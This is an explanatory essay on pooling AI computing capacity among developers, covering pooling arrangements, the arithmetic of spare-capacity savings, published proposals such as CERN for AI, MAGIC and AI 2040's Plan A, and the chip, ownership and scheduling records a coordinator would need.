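# Pooling compute among AI developers and the data and authority a coordinator needs

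## What is compute pooling, and what does a coordinator do?

In compute pooling, several owners of computing capacity make it available to several users under one set of rules. In artificial intelligence, this capacity, called compute, consists mainly of specialised chips in data centres, and individual companies mostly use it themselves or rent it out on their own terms. A pool needs someone to run it, and this coordinator may be a company, a public agency or an international body. Proposals differ widely on how much the coordinator should be able to learn about its members' chips and how much authority it should have. One view is that to do its job it needs a right to its members' records and the power to give them binding orders.

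AI developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data, which takes more computation than any other stage of making one (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. Both take place on clusters, which are groups of chips that work as a single system. Developers usually keep a training cluster in one place because communication between distant chips wastes time. A pool of a thousand chips spread across ten companies' sites can therefore handle inference for customers well enough, but it is a poor substitute for a thousand chips at one site for training a large model.

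Compute use is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour. A cluster of 128 chips that runs for four weeks supplies 86,016 GPU-hours, and so does a cluster of 512 chips that runs for one week. Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By this method, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses peak speeds from specification sheets, but a chip's real usefulness depends on the job, so if a coordinator swapped members' chips at this rate, a member would sometimes get less useful compute than it gave up.

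### Who holds the compute

Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of them were operating, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of the total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

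Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a different list for users, with median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, the former xAI. These add up to about 6.1 million, less than two fifths of the AI compute running worldwide, so a pool of all the leading American developers would still leave out most of it.

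OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, some of which have rival AI labs. Some of the capacity that runs their models serves the cloud companies' own products, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to move such capacity to research. An agreement among developers alone could therefore leave out the firms that own the machines, hold many of the records and have some control over how the machines are used.

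Compute is even more concentrated by country. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the American share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. These percentages are rough because their chart counts only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the United States, a small part of world sales.

### Four arrangements

People apply the language of pooling to schemes that have rather little in common. The main difference is who has hold of the chips.

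In a joint facility, the members buy or build one cluster and divide its time. Gajewski and Conrad (2023), of what is now the compute broker San Francisco Compute, invited AI startups to do this. Instead of each of K startups buying N chips, the group would buy N × K. A job scheduler, the software that decides which work runs on which chips and when, would then give each startup time in proportion to its stake. A startup that could otherwise use 128 chips for a month could use 512 for a week and have its model sooner, and unclaimed chips would go to whoever had work waiting. In October 2026, more than 14 universities in ten American states also launched a consortium to build shared facilities, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*.

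With a shared scheduler, each owner keeps its own machines and the scheduler sends other people's jobs to them. Scientists ran computing grids this way long before the AI boom. The handbook *Grid Resource Management* explains that a grid-level scheduler usually neither owns nor controls the machines; it submits jobs to each site with no more permissions than an ordinary user. According to Sources' newsletter report *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*, the startup AMP wants to do something similar for AI, modelled on the electricity grid operator PJM, and also owns no data centres or chips.

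In an emergency reserve, members control their own chips in normal times but promise to hand over a set share if a specified event occurs, much as oil-importing countries hold stocks in case supply is interrupted. Members give up little until the reserve is called on, but then each has a reason to decide that its own work is too important to set aside.

In the last arrangement, rules limit how each company uses its own chips. This isn't pooling, because no capacity changes hands, but it often comes up in the same discussions. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to slow down by moving compute out of capabilities research, which is work that makes models more capable. In their example, that share drops from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The company would log all its workloads in GPU-hours, sort them into capabilities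 work and everything else, and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks. It would still have to produce much the same records that a pool's coordinator would ask for, including an estimate of how many chips are idle.

Direct competitors can also lease very large amounts of compute from each other without a pool, a coordinator or common rules. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A pool has to offer its members something they cannot get from such a lease.

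### What pooling can save

One possible benefit of pooling is scale, on which Abecassis and colleagues base their case for a multinational pool. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so several countries can split a bill that none could pay alone. But inference costs rise with the number of users in each country, and sharing does not eliminate them.

The other gain is that firms need less spare capacity. Suppose that four firms each need 100 units of compute on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 30. To avoid running short, each firm holds 160 units, which is two standard deviations above its average need. If demand follows a bell curve, this is enough about 98% of the time. Without pooling, the four firms hold 640 units in total.

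Now let them pool. Average demand is 400 units either way, but the swings partly cancel, because one firm's busy week may fall in another's quiet one. How far they cancel depends on the correlation between the firms' demands, written ρ, which is 0 when the demands are independent and 1 when they move together. For n firms with the same average μ and the same standard deviation σ, the variance of total demand is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². A pool that holds k standard deviations of spare therefore needs a capacity of

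C = nμ + kσ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

With n = 4, μ = 100, σ = 30 and k = 2, the results are these:

| Correlation between firms | Standard deviation of total demand | Capacity the pool needs | Saving against 640 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 520 | 120 (19%) |
| 0.5 | about 95 | about 590 | about 50 (8%) |
| 1 | 120 | 640 | none |

When members' demands rise and fall together, adding members reduces the spare capacity each must contribute only up to a point. As n grows, each member's contribution falls towards kσ√ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is about 42 units. A firm on its own needs 60 and each firm in a pool of four needs 47, so adding more firms to that pool can reduce each contribution by only about 5 more units.

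So the value of pooling depends heavily on ρ, which is probably well above zero for AI developers because they sell similar products to people who keep similar hours. Alderson (2026) observes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that demand for Anthropic's models seems to peak when Europe and America are both at work. Anthropic responded by counting use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits. A competitor with customers in the same places will see much the same peak. Slower swings in demand also affect the whole industry. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times from autumn 2026, found that the rent on an H100 under a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year and that some companies were signing for more capacity than they needed as a hedge.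 A pool would try to reduce the need for this private spare capacity, but developers have little to lend one another when they are all short in the same month.

The correlation between developers' demands is not perfect. xAI had a data centre to lease when Anthropic desperately needed one. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that late in 2026 brokers were describing startups that had rented too many servers and were looking for takers. Competition also makes demands diverge, since customers who give up on one chatbot often move to another. But these mismatches last for months, so a lease can deal with them. A standing pool is more useful for shorter swings, from hour to hour or week to week, and over those periods the shared working day makes developers' demands more likely to peak together. Outsiders cannot calculate ρ because developers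 rarely disclose even which chips they have.

The closest measurement comes from a single cloud provider. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts demand, adjusts the number of copies of each model in each region, and runs urgent and non-urgent requests on the same chips. On a week's record of more than 10 million real requests, for four models in three regions, the system used 25% fewer GPU-hours. That is a large saving, but some of it comes from forecasting. The provider could also see every machine and move any job, which four rivals would not be able to do at the start.

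The arithmetic also treats spare capacity as idle, which it may not be for a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training, and much research can wait until customer demand falls. A developer with a long queue of experiments can run them when demand is low, which gives it part of the gain from pooling without a partner. Any spare capacity it gave to a pool would then come out of its research. For such developers, the 19% in the table seems closer to an upper limit on the gain than a forecast of it.

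### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

Even the pool with independent demands sometimes runs short. Before pooling, each firm dealt with its own shortages. In a pool of 520 units, someone has to decide whose work waits, and the firm whose work is delayed has to accept the decision.

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three capacities that control over compute can give to those who govern AI, and all three apply to a compute pool. Visibility is the ability to track who is developing and using which AI systems. A coordinator gets it through data access, the ability to obtain and check its members' records. Allocation is influence over which systems get built, when and by whom. In a pool, this means deciding who gets which chips and in what order. Enforcement is the ability to make people comply. A coordinator has full allocation authority only when it can both make allocation decisions and enforce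 them.

One of these powers can easily exist without the others. A credit bureau sees what millions of people owe and whether they pay on time, but it doesn't make loans or collect debts. The grid scheduler assigns each job to a site but depends on that site to run it.

How much power a coordinator has to ask for depends on the arrangement. The operator of a joint facility already has most of what it needs, because its scheduler records every job, assigns the chips and can lock a member out. Where owners keep their machines, the coordinator sees the data they report and reallocates the capacity they release. An emergency reserve is harder, since the coordinator must be able, at short notice, to find out what capacity each member has and take it from an owner who is using it. For rules on a company's own chips, the coordinator must monitor use and enforce the rules, but it doesn't have to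 divide capacity between firms.

The three powers don't have to be held by one body or come from a government. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had governed for generations. In the systems that lasted, users had a say in the rules, monitors were users or answered to them, and penalties started small and grew with the offence. This is evidence that people can manage shared resources without an outside authority, but it is less clear how far it applies to AI developers. A fishing village can see its boats leave the harbour, but from outside a data centre, chips working on a new model look much like chips answering customers. Dean and Larsen worry about deceptive executives and about capabilities work labelled as something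 harmless, and they propose that a third-party auditor verify what each company publishes.

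## Who has proposed pooling compute, and in what forms?

In most proposals for pooling compute, governments or companies pay into a common project, buy new chips and share the results, while keeping the machines they already have. Fewer proposals would combine capacity that rival developers already use, by agreement or on a government's orders. These proposals need a more powerful coordinator, since the owners may prefer not to share their chips.

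### Buying a cluster together

The best-known label for a joint project is "CERN for AI", after the laboratory near Geneva where mostly European states share particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has costed one for the European Union. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, the centre's report of 2024, recommended buying about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips. They put the bill at €31.5 billion over three years:

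| Item | Assumption | Cost (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at about €65,000 each | 13 |
| Connections between chips | 28% extra within racks, 15% between racks | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | €14 million per megawatt, 470 megawatts | 6.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, 80% use, a quarter extra for overhead | 1.5 |
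| Other operations | Maintenance and administration | 1 |

On these assumptions the electricity should cost nearer €0.9 billion, but that hardly changes the total. The cluster's size is a bigger problem. Juijn and colleagues wanted Europe to match the leading companies by 2026. Measured by peak 8-bit speed, their superchips would equal about one million H100s. OpenAI alone was using well over that by the end of 2025, before the European cluster would have opened.

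The chips would sit on one to five campuses rather than in every member state. The centre's leaders would divide the computing time among three to ten research programmes. The 2024 report left the rest of the governance to a sequel. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a governing board on which each member country has one seat. Votes could depend partly on how much a country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint an executive director and stay out of daily operations, partly because ministers might otherwise favour programmes that help their own industries. Companies would contribute money and advice but have no vote. The sequel's preferred legal form is a Joint Undertaking, the type of EU body that already runs Europe's shared supercomputers.

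Since this institution would own its cluster, it could see and schedule every job there and would not need to inspect a member's other machines. The main questions the proposal leaves open are how many votes a given contribution would earn and how much each country and company would pay.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar purchase led by the United States, which would share the cost with its allies and private companies. Other buyers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the partnership would commit in advance to buying the next one. It would train one model as a pilot, then decide whether to pay for a bigger cluster. The United States would make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave. The machines would be in the United States, where its security agencies would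 protect them.

Belfield models this on the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led warplane programme that sorted partner countries into three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid and affected how soon it got the aircraft. The programme also became notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield doesn't specify the equivalent terms for AI, such as how much use of the finished model a given contribution would buy. Allies and investors would surely ask about these terms before they paid.

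A third version leaves out both the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some computing capacity but too little to stay at the frontier alone. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the models in proportion. The partnership would start with Europe's public machines, such as the German supercomputer Jupiter with its 24,000 chips, and with five planned "gigafactories" of more than 100,000 chips each.

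These machines belong to different countries, which makes the coordinator's job harder. Abecassis and colleagues point to federated learning, in which several centres work on the same training run while each keeps control of its own hardware and data. That makes it easier for a government to take part, but it slows training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. It also lets each country withdraw its chips in the middle of a run. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed leaders to make fast decisions under the oversight of member states, but they leave the details to the founders, including whether to license the finished models or release them openly. Someone would still need the authority to tell a national computing centre to put the joint run ahead of its own users.

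### Combining the compute that companies already use

Existing developers could also contribute part of their own capacity. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a CERN for AI that would grow out of today's companies. He puts pooling compute late in the plan. Companies and countries would first develop secure chips and data centres together, because otherwise whatever they built could be stolen. At this stage, companies might share a site's power supply and guards but keep their chips separate. Next, they would test one another's models and agree on safety rules. After that, they would combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to train more capable systems.

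The commitments would grow in small steps. One company might assign 1% of its compute to the project, a second company would match it, and the first would then increase its share to 3%. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, 1% of OpenAI's compute would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents and 3% about 52,000. These shares are small, so OpenAI would lose little if its partners backed out. Brundage suggests combining this with an assurance contract, under which nobody's promise takes effect until enough others have signed.

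A coordinator of this kind could compel companies to do very little at first, but it would still need data. If a rival contributes 1% of its compute, a company has to know whether the chips are new or old, and whether they are available all day or only at night. Without verified compute disclosures, the easiest way for a company to match a rival is to exaggerate its own contribution. Brundage expects that the companies would need special permission under antitrust law, and leaves open how they would divide the commercial rights to what they made together.

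A government could also force companies to combine their compute. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the leading American company slows down to make its AI safer and loses much of its lead over China. The president then uses the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on defence supplies, to shut down the frontier projects of five trailing American companies and have most of their compute sold to the leader. The leader's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

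This is fiction, so it is evidence only of what some forecasters find plausible. Even together, the leading American developers were using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so to get one company to 50%, a president would have had to take capacity from cloud companies' other customers as well as from rival labs.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, outlines the legal route such a president might take. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. The government could use the DPA to make companies accept its contracts and to control the distribution of chips, so that nobody outside its project had enough compute for a frontier training run. The companies would remain private in name. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether this would work, particularly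 without approval from Congress or the courts.

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a centralised project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones, and whenever "effective compute" (the raw amount adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set factor. Congress would authorise a board of technical experts to approve or refuse new training runs. So even with legal control of every chip, the leaders of a merged project would need rules to get information from their own laboratories.

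### Stopping everyone else

Several proposals also restrict training outside the project. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) called for a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would fund it, share the benefits, and order cloud companies to block any other training run above a certain size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In some versions, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank" that lent capacity remotely and monitored how borrowers used it.

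Hausenloy and colleagues argued that this ban would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. That tracking covers developers who rent chips, but Google and Meta own large numbers of chips and would be reporting on themselves. For the longer term, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed tighter tracking of chip sales. They did not cover which laws would enforce the ban or whether governments would agree to it.

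Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes more detailed rules for a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models above 10²⁷ operations, and would have to accept oversight to verify that those models could not automate much of AI research. Countries that refused to stop frontier training would lose access to AI-related trade.

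Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Hausenloy and colleagues expected MAGIC's limit to fall over time, as better algorithms made small training runs more dangerous. A coordinator in charge of such a limit would have to keep revising it, and each revision would determine which companies needed the coordinator's permission.

The voting rules determine who would hold this authority. The United States would have 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules would receive 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies' shares would carry no votes. The United States could therefore decide any ordinary question alone. A major decision, such as deploying a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore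 block a deployment by itself, but it would need the agreement of at least five other founders to approve one.

Forethought presents all this as work in progress and expects to be wrong on many specifics. The draft treaty requires oversight of members' large training runs but doesn't specify who would inspect which data centres, or what records their owners would have to hand over.

Belfield would avoid a ban by having chipmakers sell their newest chips first to the American-led partnership, if it did well, and eventually perhaps to nobody else for a set period. Once the partnership had trained its model, it could pass the chips on to licensed companies and move to the next generation. A private developer could then join, build on the partnership's models or train smaller ones of its own. This would affect rivals much as a ban would, but the coordinator would need power over a few chipmakers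 rather than over the developers' data centres. It would work slowly, since developers would keep the chips they had already bought.

### A regime for two rivals

All of these joint projects assume partners who broadly trust each other. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a deal between two governments that don't broadly trust each other. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

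Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, describes the two countries taking joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. The countries trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, then move them to licensed sites where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and other companies continue to train and sell models at these sites, under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise at the same time. Other countries join as observers with little say, in return for a share of the benefits.

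In Plan A, the coordinator would decide where chips go and how capable models may become, but companies would divide the work themselves and would not have to lend rivals computing time. The coordinator would need more data than any other in these proposals, because each government has to assume that the other is hiding something. Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, the remaining 1.5% would be about as much compute as the whole of xAI's Colossus 1. Plan A calculates that a secret programme of this relative size would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage, and sets the deal's timetable accordingly.

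Astral Codex Ten describes the agreement as "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side tries to cheat. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that the two governments would still have to trust the first declarations of who has which chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, work on several essential verification methods is behind schedule or has not begun. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for data centres is only one to two years away. Even if that is right, the equipment can monitor only the sites where it is installed, so the first count of chips would remain the weak point.

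### Sharing with smaller users

Schemes for smaller users are much less ambitious, and some already operate. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since 2024. Government agencies and companies contribute computing time and other resources, researchers apply for them, and the organisers choose among the applications. The organisers control only what contributors have offered. A proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve would use a similar approach in emergencies.

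The EU has built more of its own capacity. The EU and participating countries jointly fund supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC, and both scientists and startups can use them. EuroHPC's AI Factories programme adds machines and support for AI work. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's eight supercomputers in 2024, most of them from older generations. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. At the time, no single EuroHPC site could expect to acquire more than about 5,000 of Nvidia's next superchips. EuroHPC has since added a much larger machine, Jupiter, but Petropoulos and colleagues still judged in 2025 that AI Factories lacked the scale and concentration for frontier training.

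NAIRR and EuroHPC show that a coordinator can allocate compute without the power to take it from an unwilling owner. They are weaker evidence that this would work among frontier developers. A university with no cluster gains from almost any allocation, and a company that donates a little capacity can still run its business as before. Frontier developers would be giving up compute they could use to compete with the recipients.

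### One project or several?

The most contested question is whether to merge frontier developers into one project. Supporters argue mainly that a merger would reduce racing. Closely matched companies have reason to skimp on safety, since a cautious one may fall behind. A single project with a large lead could pause to test its models. Forethought thinks pauses of even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI is speeding up its own development.

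But a merger ends the race only among those who join. Brundage accepts that the strength of outsiders would limit how long the project could wait. Forethought lists China's probable absence as a drawback of a project led by democracies, because it could lead to racing or conflict. An outsider might speed up for fear of what the merged project would do with its lead. Belfield replies that a joint project would frighten other countries less than a purely American one, since a president could hardly plan a surprise attack with AI if several allied governments had to know about it. This is a fairly convincing case for including allies, but it doesn't help much if China objects to the whole alliance.

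Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five (including safety and legitimacy), second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgement, but they suggest why allied projects attract more support in written proposals than from governments.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether a merged project would be more secure. Both worry mainly that someone will steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief who has them can run the model. Supporters say that the best security engineers are now spread across separate companies, and that companies can't resist a determined state without government help. Belfield noted in 2024 that none of these companies had reached even the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level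 meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Critics answer that a merged project would put everyone's secrets in a single target, and that each extra partner would bring more people who could leak them. For example, Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen working on the American bomb.

Suppose four companies have equally valuable models, and a foreign intelligence service has a 20% chance of stealing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of stealing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Merging the four projects would make theft more likely only if the merged project had more than a 59% chance of being robbed, but the thief would get the work of all four companies. Merging looks better if one bad leak is enough to cause a catastrophe, but it may not if the damage grows with the amount stolen.

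Supporters have proposed some ways to limit the loss. Brundage would divide trade secrets among teams so that no single defector knew them all, and Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each founding country part of the key material needed to recover them. Neither method protects against compromised equipment. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing supply chains could have Chinese sabotage devices deep inside its data centres, and that moving production to America would take years. A merger would not fix this by itself, but separate companies have the same problem because they buy much the same hardware.

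Critics' third worry is concentrated power. Whoever controlled the only frontier project could control a technology that other countries, businesses and armies had come to depend on. Belfield concedes that an allied partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, but argues that the cost of training is concentrating the industry anyway. That is a reason to expect few projects, but it doesn't justify having only one, because with four, a customer or government that distrusts one developer can still go to another.

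Brundage proposes separating control of the chips from their location, so that one project could hold them while many governments, experts and ordinary citizens take part in decisions about them. Forethought adds physical safeguards to protect partners if the United States tried to seize the project. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could use "kill switches". But a kill switch can only turn machines off, so a small country that wanted the project to use more compute for safety, or to give that country's hospitals better access, would have to threaten to shut everything down or win a vote that the United States controls.

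A related dispute concerns the diversity of research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several research groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised body. Juijn and colleagues reply that companies already copy one another, and that a public institution could deliberately support neglected research. The institution Juijn and colleagues propose would add a competitor and leave the others in place, so their argument supports a large public cluster much better than a monopoly.

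Finally, combined compute could bring dangerous AI sooner. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers were together using about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. A merged project couldn't use all of it on one training run because the data centres are too far apart, but it could run many more experiments. It would also combine the companies' trade secrets. Brundage expects progress to accelerate when that happens, because companies often seem surprised by one another's results and so must know different things.

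Supporters mostly accept this downside. Forethought would accept getting AGI earlier in exchange for more control over its development, including the ability to stop. That trade is worthwhile only if the project uses its lead to slow down when it matters, and its members would have reasons not to, since they would have paid for enormous clusters and would be waiting for a return. Under Forethought's rules, deploying a model counts as a major decision, but starting a larger training run does not. The United States could order a larger run alone, provided that it kept to a safety policy that members had approved by a two-thirds vote.

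## What would a coordinator need to know?

Any coordinator needs records of chips and the jobs they run, but how much it needs to know depends on its role. A coordinator that lends out spare machines can manage with a short list of what companies are offering, while one that enforces a limit on research needs a complete account of each company's compute and some way to check it.

### What "1,000 spare chips" leaves out

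If a company tells the coordinator of a pool that it will have 1,000 spare chips next week, the coordinator still doesn't know how many GPUs that is or what type they are, so it can't tell which jobs will fit. Nvidia's GB200 superchip, for example, contains two Blackwell GPUs, and each GPU contains two pieces of silicon, or dies. The 1,000 chips could be 500 GPUs if the company is counting dies, or 2,000 if it is counting superchips. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, Epoch AI took him to be counting dies, which makes 3 million GPUs.

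Public sources are a poor substitute for a developer's own count of its chips. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, from which Epoch AI inferred the number of chips. Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about three quarters as much capacity as OpenAI. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the gap. If a pool charged its members by size, Anthropic's share would differ by almost a factor of two depending on which figure the pool used. Developers who give their models away also disclose little. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform and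 found little information about the chips used to train them.

The coordinator also has to know where the chips are and who owns the company using them, because the legality of a job may depend on both. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The test is the nationality of the customer's ultimate parent company. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so the same customer could be a legal problem in Malaysia but not in Virginia.

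A coordinator would also need to know how the chips are networked. Small groups of chips with slow links are little use for training a large model, so a coordinator that assigned training runs by chip count alone would often choose the wrong site. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute it can use for its most advanced models, because the rented chips are in much larger clusters.

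A coordinator would also need to know whether a company has the right to lend its chips. xAI owns Colossus 1 and Anthropic rents it, so a coordinator that didn't check this could count the same machines twice. A lease may also forbid the renter from lending the chips to others. Cloud companies can also use a lot of capacity to offer a developer's models to their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity Microsoft uses this way could be up to 25% as large as OpenAI's own fleet. Unless the coordinator knows who owns the chips and what the lease allows, it may order a company to hand over machines that the company can't redirect.

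The coordinator also needs a definition of "spare" compute, because it can't schedule a loan without knowing which hours are really free. Dean and Larsen count three things as idle compute: machines that are down, new racks that have not started work, and hot spares, which are working machines kept ready to replace any that fail. In one example, they suppose that 7% of a company's compute is idle. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been about 120,000 H100-equivalents, but a borrower could have used only part of it. The broken machines are useless, and lending the hot spares would leave the owner's own jobs exposed to failures.

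If every chip is busy, the coordinator has to know what kind of work each one is doing. Otherwise, it might make room for an urgent request by interrupting a customer's conversation instead of a batch of experiments.

A coordinator needs to know about contractual commitments because chips that are free today may already be reserved for later. A cloud company may have promised them to a customer, or a developer may have set them aside for a training run. As *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out, the main training run for a new model takes months of planning and needs dedicated hardware. A coordinator that sees only current use may therefore promise hours that are already taken.

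Finally, the coordinator needs a list of planned additions, because fleets grow quickly. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. If a pool had fixed its members' shares in January 2025, OpenAI's share would have been based on less than a third of the capacity it had by December. Epoch AI assumes that new chips generally take between six weeks and six months to go from sale to operation, so purchase orders give a coordinator some warning.

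### Why one chip cannot always replace another

Even with all this information, a coordinator can't treat chips as interchangeable. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A model that takes up 120 gigabytes fits on one H200 but needs two H100s, even though each chip counts as one H100-equivalent.

Software is another obstacle. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips don't run programs written for Nvidia's chips, so engineers have to adapt a model before moving it from one kind of chip to another. Anthropic already uses all three kinds. OpenAI has used mostly Nvidia chips, so an offer of Trainium chips would be worth less to OpenAI than to Anthropic, at least at first.

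Distance and security also affect what a chip is worth to a borrower. A few hundred extra kilometres would slow down training, though they would hardly affect someone using a chatbot. Whoever runs a machine may be able to copy the model on it, so a developer could sensibly prefer a slow chip in its own building to a fast one in a rival's.

H100-equivalents leave out nearly all of this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the measure an imperfect proxy, chosen because operations per second is the most useful single figure. The table shows how much that choice matters when four companies each bring 1,000 chips of a different type to a pool: H100s, H200s, Blackwell GPUs and Amazon's Trainium2s. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents first by peak 8-bit speed, Epoch AI's usual method, and then by electrical power, including each chip's share of the server and related equipment. The specifications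 for both come from Epoch AI.

| 1,000 chips of each type | H100-equivalents by speed | H100-equivalents by power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| H200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,530 | 1,440 |
| Trainium2 | 660 | 600 |
| Total | 5,190 | 4,040 |

The pool is 28% larger by the first method than by the second. The company with the Blackwell GPUs has contributed 49% of the total by speed and 36% by power, so if contributions determine shares, it will argue hard for speed. Its share would be about as small under a conversion by price as under one by power, since Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that a Blackwell GPU cost about one and a half times as much as an H100. The company with the H200s would prefer a conversion by memory, which would count its 1,000 chips as 1,760 H100s.

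Real clusters raise the same problem on a larger scale. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s at Colossus 1. Together they equal 200,000 H100s by speed and about 238,000 by memory.

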